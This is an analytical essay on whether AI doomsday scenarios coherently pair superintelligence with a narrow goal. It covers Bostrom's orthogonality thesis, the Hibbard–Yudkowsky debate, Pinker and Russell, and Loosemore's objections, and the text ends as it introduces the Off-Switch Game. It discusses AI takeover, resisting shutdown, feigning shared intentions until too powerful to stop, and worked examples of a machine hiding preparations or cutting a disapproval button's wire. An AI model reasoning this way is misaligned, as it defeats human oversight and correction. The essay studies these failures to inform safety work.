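# The objection that AI doomsday scenarios pair a general superintelligence with a narrow goal

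## The paperclip scenario and what it assumes

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than any human, whose only aim is to make as many paperclips as possible and which destroys humanity in the process. Writers who worry about advanced AI use the example to argue that great intelligence does not guarantee sensible or humane aims. Critics object that the example is inconsistent, because a mind able to outwit all of humanity would know better than to devote that ability to making paperclips. The example represents a family of scenarios that pair a very general intellect with a very narrow goal, so if that pairing makes no sense, a well-known argument that AI is dangerous becomes weaker.

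### The story and its origin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the paperclip example twice in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He first used it in a list of ways a superintelligent machine would differ from other technologies, to illustrate that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Such a machine might have service to humanity as its highest goal, he wrote, but it might equally well have the sole goal of manufacturing paperclips and resist "with all its might" any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine converts first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

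Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set the story in a paperclip factory. In a Fourmilab reviewer's retelling, the machine running the factory takes apart the planets for material and sends self-copying probes to other stars, all because the original manager didn't hire a philosopher to think through the goal. Bostrom told the interviewer for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014) that the product "could be anything." According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, paperclips make a good example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and they carry little emotional charge. The entry also gives examples with nobler goals. A machine bent on eliminating cancer could succeed at once by vaporizing every human being, and one bent on proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem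 in mathematics, might turn all available matter into computers.

In a second version of the story, nobody asks for paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom LessWrong credits with the original idea, has since explained that the makers in his version aim at some other goal, but the machine's internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from outside, such as making tiny molecular squiggles in the shape of a paperclip. A contributor to the forum thread *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* attributes this to training, which is a very imprecise way of conveying a goal. Specialists call this an inner alignment failure, because the machine can end up with the wrong goal even if the programmers specify the right one. Bostrom's version, in which the programmers specify the wrong goal, is an outer alignment failure. It is unclear who thought of paperclips first. A message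 by Yudkowsky cited in the thread is dated 11 March 2003, the same year as Bostrom's paper.

### The terms

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the definition of *superintelligence* from Bostrom's book: an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The chess computer Deep Blue does not meet this definition because it can only play chess, but a machine that also surpassed the best human chemists, negotiators and moral philosophers would.

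An *objective* is the criterion a system uses to rank outcomes, which decision theorists call a utility function. A system whose objective counts only paperclips ranks a world with eleven paperclips and no people above one with ten paperclips and eight billion people. The *intended goal* is what the makers or users wanted, which in the factory story was presumably a profitable supply of stationery.

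A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues only because it serves a final one. If someone takes a night job to pay for a sailing boat, the job is instrumental and the sailing is probably final. For the paperclip maximizer, steel is instrumental. The blog commentary *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) points out Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligence's final goals "could be" both overwhelming and "dynamically stable", and it stresses the words "could be". Such goals would outweigh any others the machine might have and would not drift.

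Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the two theses on which the scenario rests. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The name comes from geometry, because Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the axes of a graph on which almost every point represents a possible agent. The "more or less" allows for exceptions such as a very simple system, which may lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. By "intelligence" he means something like *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at prediction, planning and finding effective means to whatever goals an agent has.

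*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi would both have a use for more energy and a reason to avoid being switched off. Bostrom also lists better technology, greater intelligence and *goal preservation*, which means keeping the final goal unchanged as a way to achieve it. The claim may also apply to modest goals. Bostrom considers a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use extra resources to check, repeatedly, that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the machine and it has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

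### How the two theses lead to catastrophe

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), calls the pair of theses the "Omohundro-Bostrom theory", after Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, who had described such shared means earlier. Neither thesis yields a disaster alone. If only orthogonality held, a machine might want paperclips but be satisfied with a limited number, and if only convergence held, every superintelligence might gather resources but spend them on human welfare. Together they describe an agent that needs what people have for a goal that doesn't include them. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats" to such an agent and that "they certainly constitute physical resources."

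The argument also needs a premise about power. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which diagrams the 2014 book's reasoning, separately lists the premise that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, humans included, under its control. The map needs all three premises to reach the book's thesis that existential catastrophe, here the extinction of human civilization, is a plausible default outcome of explosive growth in machine intelligence.

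The scenario depends on the premise that the machine is powerful, as a small calculation shows. Decision theorists compare plans by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a machine values only the number of paperclips and has two plans. It can keep working for its owners, which will certainly produce one million paperclips, or it can try to seize the world's steel, which will produce one billion if it succeeds and none if it fails. If the chance of success is 1 in 10,000, seizure yields an expected 100,000 paperclips, so the machine keeps working. At 1 in 1,000, the two plans are equal. At 9 in 10, seizure yields an expected 900 million, so the machine tries to seize the steel. In all three cases it has the same goal and no regard for its owners. Bostrom makes the same point when he writes that an agent of this kind may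 cooperate for as long as cooperation serves its goal, but that if it comes to expect more from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

### The objection and its versions

To many readers, the machine in this story seems both brilliant and stupid. The LessWrong entry concedes that its conduct "may seem more like super-stupidity than super-intelligence". Müller and Cannon quote the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on this puzzle: "Superintelligent machines are feared to be too dumb to possess common sense".

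In the 2003 paper that describes the paperclip scenario, Bostrom also wrote that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of finding right answers. He added that people could enlist it to work out "the real intention of our request". The machine that dismantles the Earth would therefore be able to notice everything a reader finds absurd about doing so. Critics draw several objections from this, which differ more than they first appear to.

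The most common complaint is that a machine with a superhuman grasp of language and psychology would understand what its instructions meant. Any competent employee knows without being told that a factory manager who asks for paperclips does not want the planet turned into them, and the machine would know it too. On this view, the scenario depends on the machine taking instructions literally, as today's simpler software does, or the genies of folklore.

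A critic may accept that the machine ended up with the wrong goal but ask why it would trust that goal. The machine knows that fallible people wrote its code or chose its training, and it routinely finds errors in physics, in engineering and in its own forecasts. It would be odd if it never suspected that the instruction to make paperclips was also a mistake, particularly since the horror of billions of people would be ample evidence that it was.

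Müller and Cannon argue that the argument is flawed because it uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim about orthogonality, the word means instrumental intelligence, but in the claim about a machine beyond human control, it means *general intelligence*, the broad, human-like range of abilities that includes reflecting on goals.

Someone else may accept the logic but object that paperclips beyond a certain number are worthless, that human lives are not, and that a mind with better understanding than ours would recognize this. This objection would apply even if the machine's makers had sincerely asked for a universe of paperclips. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI, describes one way the thesis could then fail. Suppose an agent could keep wanting paperclips for their own sake only if a defect in its self-reflection hid from it how pointless they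 were. That defect might also limit its intelligence. An otherwise equally able mind that made paperclips because aliens were paying it to would not have the defect, and so would be a better strategist.

The last objection is practical. A contributor to *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* writes, "The scenario holds water if such an AI is created, but none will be," and thinks people would be unlikely to release a machine built to maximize the quantity of some physical object. Another contributor observes that a paperclip maximizer's primary goals do not include avoiding harm to people, obeying them, or shutting down on request. Such a machine in effect has no off switch, which engineers do not usually leave out.

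### Possible, stable, likely

Critics who call the scenario incoherent may mean that such a machine could not exist, that it would abandon its goal after reflecting on it, or that no real course of development would produce it. Defenders who call it coherent may mean that the combination of superintelligence and a narrow goal is possible, stable, or likely. People on both sides switch between these claims without saying so.

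Something possible can still be unstable or very improbable. Bostrom's example of instability is an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which could exist but might not remain intelligent for very long. A paperclip maximizer might similarly abandon its goal soon after someone switched it on. A pocket calculator that adds wrongly on Tuesdays is an example of something stable but improbable. It could be built and would keep making the same error, but no shop sells one.

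The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects human beings, would be easy in practice. He also thinks a machine devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate engineering claim and needs its own evidence. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, similarly argues as a separate step that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses those who argue for AI risk of a "switcheroo", in which they defend the modest claim about what could exist and then draw conclusions that need a claim about what is likely. Critics can make the opposite mistake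 and take the fact that nobody would want a paperclip maximizer as proof that the idea contradicts itself.

If a superintelligence with a narrow goal is impossible, nobody will build one, and the question of what it would conclude on reflection never arises. Otherwise, the claim that such a machine is impossible and the claim that its goal would be unstable need separate arguments. Even a proof of instability would leave some of the danger, because a machine that would abandon its goal after a year of reflection could do the damage in a week.

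The complaint that nobody would build a paperclip maximizer is about likelihood, not possibility or stability. Self-doubt and insight into value threaten the stability of the machine's goal. They would also threaten possibility if no mind could be intelligent without having that insight and being affected by it. Müller and Cannon doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds for general intelligence at all, so their objection is about possibility. The complaint about understanding could concern either possibility or likelihood. It may mean that a machine that understood its makers' intention could not pursue anything else, which would make the paperclip maximizer impossible. Or it may make the much weaker claim that makers who can explain themselves to such a machine will seldom end up giving it the wrong goal, which is about likelihood.

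## Would a superintelligence misunderstand its instructions?

The objection that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant goes back at least to 2006, when Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter on the risks of AI. His example of a design that would fail was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, which Yudkowsky's essay *Magical Categories* (2008) reprints. Hibbard proposed that engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines learned into more complex machines as emotional values, with human happiness as a reward and human unhappiness as a punishment.

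In his draft, Yudkowsky asked what would happen if the recognizer also counted a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence that used this recognizer as its values might cover the galaxy in molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that the story contradicts itself, because it makes the machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face".

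Yampolskiy (2012), who takes the danger seriously, later named this puzzle the Singularity Paradox. *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* imagines scientists ordering a superintelligent machine to make all people happy. Any human would take this to mean things like health, wealth and loving relationships. The machine might instead kill everyone, since no one would then be unhappy. It might also lobotomize people, surgically fix permanent smiles on their faces, or put them on a daily cocktail of drugs, whichever took the fewest resources. Yampolskiy concludes that such a machine, though superintelligent, "clearly lacks commonsense".

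The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the objection to a much wider audience. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he treated the ability to work out what a speaker means in context as part of intelligence itself, not a separate feature that engineers might forget to add. In a debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020), he called the scenarios "self-refuting" and said they require two kinds of idiocy. The designers would have to give the system control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it, and the supposedly intelligent system would have to pursue one goal regardless of every other effect. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has likewise argued that a superintelligent machine would know what people want.

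With its steps written out, the objection is as follows:

1. A machine able to overpower humanity would have to be superintelligent.
2. A superintelligence would understand people at least as well as people understand each other, so it would know what its makers meant by their instructions.
3. A machine that knows what its makers meant will do what they meant.
4. The makers did not mean the machine to turn the world into paperclips.
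5. Therefore a machine able to overpower humanity would not turn the world into paperclips.

Defenders of the scenario reject the third premise, which critics seldom state. They agree that the machine would know what its makers meant, but deny that it would therefore act on that knowledge.

### The smiley-face dispute

Hibbard and Yudkowsky debated this on several public mailing lists for ten days in June 2006. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) began by arguing that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recognizer more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it.

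Yudkowsky replied the next day that people judge how stupid something is by how far it is from what they themselves want. Counting a smiley face as a smile seems stupid to someone who wanted happy people. He compared this to a well-known story in which the US Army trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learned to spot cloudy days because the photographs with tanks happened to have cloudy skies. He wrote that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same thing from the same photographs. The story may not be true. In a footnote to a published version of the chapter, Yudkowsky says he could find no first-hand report of it, though he maintains that engineers often have to deal with such failures.

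He also explained why the makers might not notice the problem in time. Early on, the machine can't manufacture molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to mark that behavior wrong. Once it can, the enormous number of smileys it can produce far outweighs its makers' frowns.

In his second message, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether machines that learn by reward must fail at intelligence or at friendliness, and asked him to give a general argument instead of relying on a primitive network. Hibbard had already given up the fixed recognizer, and his newer design, from 2004, had two learning processes. One would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward, and the other would learn how to behave, with human happiness as its reward.

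In his reply on 12 June, Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a human smile, and added that an ordinary network could too. The two images are different strings of ones and zeros, so comparing them is enough to tell them apart. Whether the machine puts both images in the category it values is a separate question, and the images alone don't determine the answer.

He illustrated this with two sets of data. In the first, the makers have labelled three human smiles as positive and twelve other things (dogs, cats, boats and a car) as negative. The second contains eighteen unlabelled things that the machine meets after it has become superintelligent, including two human smiles, three tiny smiley faces and some galaxies. A rule that accepts only human smiles and a rule that accepts anything in the shape of a smile both fit all fifteen labelled examples. They disagree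 only about the three smiley faces, and nothing in the new data shows which rule is right.

A superintelligence could find out which rule its makers had in mind by studying them, but it would still score outcomes by whichever rule it had acquired in training.

Hibbard replied that people broadly agree on how to classify things, which is how they understand each other. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to agree with them too, "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". His argument therefore covers only machines that already value agreement, and someone has to give them that value. Yudkowsky had also asked what would count as agreement. Tiny molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" might satisfy a machine with Hibbard's newer design just as well as people's approval would.

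However, Hibbard was right to ask for a general argument, and he didn't get one. Yudkowsky showed that a machine could learn the wrong rule from correctly labelled examples, which refutes the charge of contradiction, but he did not show that a machine trained by reward must do so. The tank story also illustrates his point poorly. The network had no information about its trainers or what they were looking for, so its failure was a failure to understand, whereas a superintelligence would understand what its trainers wanted and might still have the wrong rule.

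### Knowing and caring

This could happen in a simple planning machine that uses a model of the world to predict the outcome of each available plan. The machine scores each predicted outcome by its objective and carries out the plan with the highest expected score. What its makers meant is a fact about the world, so it belongs in the model. A more intelligent machine will have a better model, which will represent this fact in more detail. But the fact affects the score only if the objective refers to it. An objective that counts paperclips does not refer to it, and improving the model will not change the objective.

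People can also understand what someone meant without acting on it. A tax adviser may understand what the legislature wanted a tax relief to achieve and still sell clients a scheme that defeats that purpose.

In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), Yudkowsky responds to people who feared that an AI able to rewrite its own code would throw off the constraints its programmers had put there. He asks of any such decision, "And where does that decision come from?" His answer is that there is no second agent behind the code with wishes of its own. By the same reasoning, there is no second agent to notice a mismatch between what the machine is doing and what its makers wanted, and to correct their mistakes.

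Yudkowsky made the second point in a 2011 passage, which Loosemore quotes at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). Any tendency an AI had to reinterpret its code would have to come from the code, or from whatever training had produced in its place. Even competent programmers, Yudkowsky wrote, tend to picture an AI as an agent "handed its own code as a set of instructions", which it can reinterpret if the programmer has made an error. Loosemore, an AI researcher, thinks a well-designed machine would have a tendency to reinterpret its code, because it would know that its own reasoning was fallible. But that tendency would depend on the machine's design, and understanding its makers would not be enough to produce it.

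In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*. The machine achieves its final goal as the programmers defined it, but in a way that defeats their purpose. If the goal is to make people smile, the machine might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the programmers change the goal to making people happy, it might implant electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence might well know nobody meant this, but points out that its final goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. Their intentions would matter to it only as a means to that goal. For example, it might study them so that it could pretend to share them until it was too powerful to stop.

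This also resolves Yampolskiy's paradox. "Common sense" can mean knowing which plans other people would find monstrous or absurd, or refusing to carry them out. Most people do both, so a machine with only the knowledge looks stupid. But the machine that performs the lobotomies could predict everyone's horror more accurately than any human could. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* gives the same account of Yudkowsky's view. The machine would listen to its programmers' protests, understand them and accept that they now saw its goal as a mistake, but "It just won't care".

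Critics have sometimes read Yudkowsky as predicting that machines would find human values hard to understand. In May 2024 he added a note to his old essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* to deny this. He says the essay was about how complicated human values are, which matters for what a superintelligence would have to want, not for what it could predict. A denial written so long afterwards would not be strong evidence by itself, but he wrote much the same in an email of 12 June 2006. The critics' reading is still somewhat understandable, because a story in which a machine treats a smiley face as a smile does sound like it is about a machine that can't see the difference.

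### Pinker and Russell on the word "intelligent"

Russell told Pinker that they should stop using the word "intelligent", because Pinker seemed to use it for something that always behaves as people would wish. A superintelligence would then be safe by definition, but the definition doesn't help anyone build such a machine, and it doesn't make other powerful machines less dangerous. Pinker agreed that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace, but disagreed with Russell about what to call it, describing it as "self-evidently unintelligent".

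Pinker's position is also hard to reconcile with his other statements. Earlier in the same conversation he said that what an agent wants and how it gets it are logically independent questions, an idea he credited to the philosopher David Hume. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes him as writing in 2015 that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself". If so, we can't infer how intelligent a machine is from the fact that it has only one goal.

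Pinker's argument from engineering is stronger, and it concerns what people are likely to build. Car designers care about more than speed, so they also fit brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. Pinker asks why anyone would design a far more powerful machine with less care, and he expects its designers to test it first.

Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine with many goals still has to trade them off against each other, which produces a single ranking of possible futures. That ranking needs to match the one people would give, and he thinks it inevitably won't, because people will leave things out of the objective. Even an objective with a thousand terms might lack a million others. His example is the colour of the sky. No list of human values mentions it, because nobody is thinking of changing the sky to orange with pink stripes, but many people would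 be very upset if someone did.

Russell added that a powerful optimizer tends to push whatever its objective omits to an extreme. Suppose a factory's objective covers output, wages, noise and worker safety but not the river beside it, and each extra litre of river water used for cooling lets the factory make one more clip. Because the objective doesn't penalize using the water, the best plan under that objective uses all of it, even if each litre adds only a thousandth of a clip.

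If Russell is right, the danger doesn't depend on the goal being as absurdly narrow as making paperclips. A long and sensible list of goals could also lead to disaster if it left out something important. Pinker was not persuaded, and pointed out that the frightening stories all involve systems with one goal. Russell said he didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings. He was arguing only that this way of designing machines can fail.

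### An invented example

The earlier calculation about seizing the world's steel left out what the machine knows about its makers. This variant, also with invented numbers, includes that knowledge. A paperclip maximizer can follow either the plan its makers intended, which will certainly produce one million clips, or a harmful plan that would produce one trillion clips if nobody stopped it and none if somebody did. The machine knows its makers would hate the harmful plan and puts the chance that they will stop it at 99%. The harmful plan still has an expected yield of ten billion clips, ten thousand times that of the intended plan, so the machine chooses the harmful one.

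The machine has not misunderstood anything. It used what it knew about its makers only to estimate the chance that they would stop it. If it understood them better still, it might find a way to hide its preparations and reduce that chance to 1 in 2, which would raise the expected yield of the harmful plan to 500 billion clips. But it might instead learn that its makers were so vigilant that the plan had only one chance in ten million of succeeding. The expected yield would then fall to 100,000 clips, and the machine would do as its makers intended.

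In a 2023 email exchange with the writer Richard Hanania, part of which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Pinker complains that people who worry about AI add one dubious assumption to another until they are far beyond anything experience can support. The example can't answer this general complaint, because its result depends on figures nobody knows. But one consistent example is enough to answer the charge that the scenario contradicts itself.

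### Telling the machine to do what its makers meant

An obvious remedy is to include the makers' wishes in the objective. Suppose they program the machine to subtract ten trillion clips from its score if they disapprove of what it does. They are certain to disapprove of the harmful plan, whether or not they can stop it, so that plan would score about minus ten trillion and the machine would choose the intended plan instead. This works as long as the machine measures their disapproval accurately.

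If the programmers instead define disapproval as someone pressing a red button, a machine that knows this can cut the button's wire before it does anything else.

| Plan | Expected clips | Expected penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended plan | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| Harmful plan, no penalty | 10 billion | 0 | 10 billion |
| Harmful plan, penalty for real disapproval | 10 billion | 10 trillion | about −10 trillion |
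| Harmful plan, penalty for a button press, wire cut first | 10 billion | 0 | 10 billion |

Cutting the wire doesn't have to be certain to work, because the harmful plan still scores higher than the intended one if the chance of the button registering a press is below about 1 in 1,000. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but it would also give the machine a stronger reason to disable the button. Even a machine following the intended plan would improve its expected score by cutting the wire. If there is one chance in a million that somebody will lean on the button by accident, the expected penalty is ten million clips, ten times what the intended plan produces.

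The essay to which Yudkowsky added his note in 2024 tells a similar story about the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a specified outcome happen by resetting time until it does. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't understand English, so the user tells it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device has a regret button and strongly disfavours any future in which the user presses it, but a burning beam falls on the user before they can. The story shows that penalising a button press is different from penalising regret, but because the Outcome Pump has no mind, the story isn't evidence that an intelligent machine would misunderstand its instructions.

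A better definition might refer to what is in people's minds instead of to a button. In the 2011 passage that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky calls it an extremely good idea to have code that checks the machine's goals against its programmers' intentions. He then warns that a machine whose goal was to maximize the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that is supposed to consult its programmers before acting has already broken the rule if it operates on them first. He is right about a rule that forbids the machine to act without permission, but Yudkowsky was describing a quantity for the machine to maximize, which it could do by means nobody had in mind. A permission rule would forbid the surgery, but the programmers would still have to define what counted as acting and as permission.

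Hibbard ran into the same difficulty with his own design. In his message of 7 June 2006 he listed conditions for a fair test of it. The machine should count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that killing unhappy people wouldn't raise its score. It should combine people's happiness by a method such as averaging, so that it couldn't improve its score simply by changing the number of people. It should also give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as "Rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic", which was unkind, since these are sensible precautions. But Hibbard would not have needed them if understanding were enough, because they guard against plans that a machine might choose even if it understood human beings perfectly.

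Critics can reply that the makers could tell the machine to make paperclips in the way they mean and leave it to work out the details. If this instruction really became the machine's objective, the machine would use its superior understanding to do what the makers meant, and it would see problems with the red button that they had missed. But the makers have to give it that objective, or train it in a way that produces it, before it is superintelligent, so they can't ask the finished machine how to build it. A finished machine whose objective still counted clips could tell them exactly where they went wrong, but it would have no reason of its own to correct the error. How hard it is to give a machine the right objective is a practical question. Today's language models usually follow the intended sense of a request, which gives some reason to think it is easier than Yudkowsky expected in 2006.

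### Where the objection succeeds

The objection does defeat stories in which the machine misunderstands what people meant. A machine that sincerely believed a factory manager wanted the Earth dismantled, or that mistook molecular smiley faces for happy people, would not be a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to surpass humans at understanding people, among other things. The folklore genie who innocently takes a wish literally is a poor model of a superintelligence for the same reason.

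Some defenders have written as if they had this kind of machine in mind. Torres says that a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible "will simply do what it's told". But a machine that did what it was told, in the ordinary sense, would make a reasonable number of paperclips and stop. Loosemore quotes a 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Helm about a "Golem Genie" that "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values". Hibbard's objection applies fully if this means that the genie can't grasp anything vaguer, since any competent human assistant can, but it doesn't apply if the genie grasps the vaguer meaning and acts only on the precise specification.

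The objection also works against the claim that a machine whose real objective was to do what its makers meant would become more dangerous as it understood them better. Such a machine might still make mistakes, particularly if its makers disagreed or didn't know what they wanted, but greater intelligence would tend to reduce those mistakes. The paperclip maximizer's objective, by contrast, doesn't include what its makers meant, so understanding them better gives it no reason to make fewer paperclips.

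## When a machine would reinterpret its own goal

Loosemore bases his main argument on the premise that a superintelligence would know about both its makers and its own weaknesses. In his example, a machine told to maximize human happiness decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip. He imagines the programmers reminding the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, and saying that a design error which makes it act against their intentions is a perfect example. Loosemore thinks the scenario makes sense only if the machine answers "I don't care".

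### The Doctrine of Logical Infallibility

Loosemore lists several things such a machine would know about itself. Many of its abstract concepts have no clear boundaries in the world. New information may overturn what it believes, and the probabilities it works with contain errors. Its reasoning methods may still be under revision, with unexpected effects on its conclusions. It has limited computing power, so it must cut its searches short, and a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop.

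A machine that knew all this and still treated its conclusions as beyond question would be following what Loosemore calls the *Doctrine of Logical Infallibility*. He thinks no intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction. He says his argument requires only that the machine be logically consistent, not that it think like a human or share human values.

He blames the doctrine on a kind of design he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores knowledge as symbols that each stand for something in the world, and combines them into statements with degrees of truth. Its goals are statements of the same kind. A goal-management component breaks them into smaller steps and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

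His alternative is a *swarm relaxation* system, which consists of many small elements that may mean nothing individually. They keep adjusting to one another until they settle into a state that satisfies as many weak constraints as possible. A weak constraint is a consideration that others can outweigh. The system handles its goals in the same way, so one badly worded statement can't determine its behavior by itself. Loosemore counts about seven billion people as working examples of swarm relaxation systems, but he knows of no working logical system with general intelligence.

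He ends by predicting that a logical system would notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself as a swarm system. It would also use the most secure place available for the code that checks its goals against its programmers' intentions. He concludes that even the worst-designed machine would make itself safe.

### Doubting the plan and doubting the goal

Whether there is a contradiction depends on what the machine doubts. Suppose a paperclip maximizer has a furnace that will produce 500 million clips, and its planner recommends a new one that should produce a billion. The machine knows that its planner makes mistakes, and it estimates a 40% chance that the planner is wrong here and the new furnace will produce nothing.

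If the machine installs the new furnace immediately, the expected yield is 600 million clips. It could instead run a trial first, which would reduce output by 10 million clips but show whether the planner was right. If the planner was wrong, the machine would keep the old furnace. The expected yield is then 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 790 million clips, so the machine runs the trial. This machine does not follow the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, since it tests its planner's conclusion and has good reason to listen to any engineer who thinks the furnace is faulty.

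Now the engineers tell the machine that nobody ever wanted more than a million clips, and it assigns a 99.9% probability that they are right. But its objective counts clips whether or not anybody wanted them, so the expected yield is 790 million either way.

A different objective would reverse the decision. If the machine lost a point for every clip nobody wanted, stopping at a million clips would score one million, and going ahead with the trial and the better furnace would score about minus 786 million. The machine is equally unsure of itself under both objectives, but only the second refers to what its makers wanted.

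In their speech to the machine with the dopamine drip, the programmers conflate doubt about what the drip will do with doubt about the machine's goal. If the machine has misjudged what the drip will do, it has made an error by its own standards, because its plan may fail. Having the wrong goal is an error by the programmers' standards, but it is an error by the machine's standards only if the machine's objective refers to the programmers' intentions.

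The same distinction limits Loosemore's prediction about self-repair. A paperclip maximizer would have reason to fix a planner that ignored context, because a better planner would make more clips. It might even rebuild itself as a swarm system, but it would choose the new design by how many clips it expected the design to make. A design that deferred to its programmers would probably make fewer.

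Swarm systems can avoid the disaster if they have suitable constraints. Suppose a system gives the drip plan +5 because people will report being happy, −4 because they are resisting, and −4 because the programmers object. The total is −3, so it drops the plan. If its training had given the resistance and the objection a weight of −1 each, the total would be +3 and it would go ahead. The weights rank the possible plans, so they amount to an objective, just as Russell said of a machine with many goals. Loosemore is right that such a system is less likely to fail from a single mistake, but whether the programmers' objection stops the plan still depends on the weights.

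### Loosemore's answers to his critics

Several LessWrong readers objected that nobody believed in the doctrine, because the machine would ignore protests because of its goal, not out of confidence in its reasoning. One reader suggested that Loosemore was really describing "goal infallibility". A machine can be mistaken about how to reach its final goal, but it may have no further standard for judging the goal itself mistaken.

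Loosemore answered that the doctrine was just a label for how these machines behave. He gave the example of a robot gardener sent to pick strawberries, whose planner concludes with certainty that it must use a flamethrower. The robot knows that the kitchen will receive smears of charcoal, and it hears the people there protesting. If it is built to go ahead anyway, Loosemore argued, it acts as though it believed its planner could never be wrong, whatever it knows about its faults.

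The example is persuasive because using the flamethrower defeats the robot's own goal. If the goal is to bring edible strawberries to the kitchen, burnt ones don't count, and a competent planner would not recommend the flamethrower. If the goal is only to remove strawberries from their plants, the flamethrower might score well, but then burning the fruit doesn't conflict with the goal. Loosemore needs the first goal to make the behaviour irrational and the second to explain why the planner recommends it.

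Another reader distinguished doing something foolish because you think it is right from doing it while knowing it is foolish. Loosemore saw no substantial difference in this case, and said the people who proposed such machines had not made clear what the machines would be thinking. He also reported that Omohundro, whose work he was criticizing, had agreed in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the systems they were discussing. Omohundro may have meant only that these systems have fixed goals, which the critics also accepted.

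The two sides were also imagining different machines. Loosemore pictured one in which knowledge and goals belong to a single system, so a conflict between them would need some explanation. His critics pictured one that keeps its goals separate from its knowledge, so learning about a conflict would not by itself change the goals. Neither picture fits every possible machine, but the critics need only one workable design to show that the scenario is possible, while Loosemore has to rule out every such design.

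He agreed that certain planning mechanisms would produce the behaviour he criticized. His strongest answer was that a machine using one would make such absurd decisions throughout its development that it would never learn enough to outwit humanity. This is plausible if the machine plans badly, but less convincing if it plans well and has the wrong goal, because it could then learn about the world as well as any other machine.

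Loosemore also complained that his critics kept changing the question. He argued that the scenarios are supposed to show that a machine can go wrong even if its engineers do their best, so critics can't fairly reject an obvious safeguard because the engineers might forget it. A reader replied that the stories are only illustrations, and that engineers can't expect to think of every failure in advance. Both points are reasonable, but they concern how likely a mistake is, not whether the machine would correct it.

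### A machine that is unsure of its goal

It is possible to design a machine that treats its own goal as uncertain and tries to find out what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) analysed a simple case involving a robot and a human.

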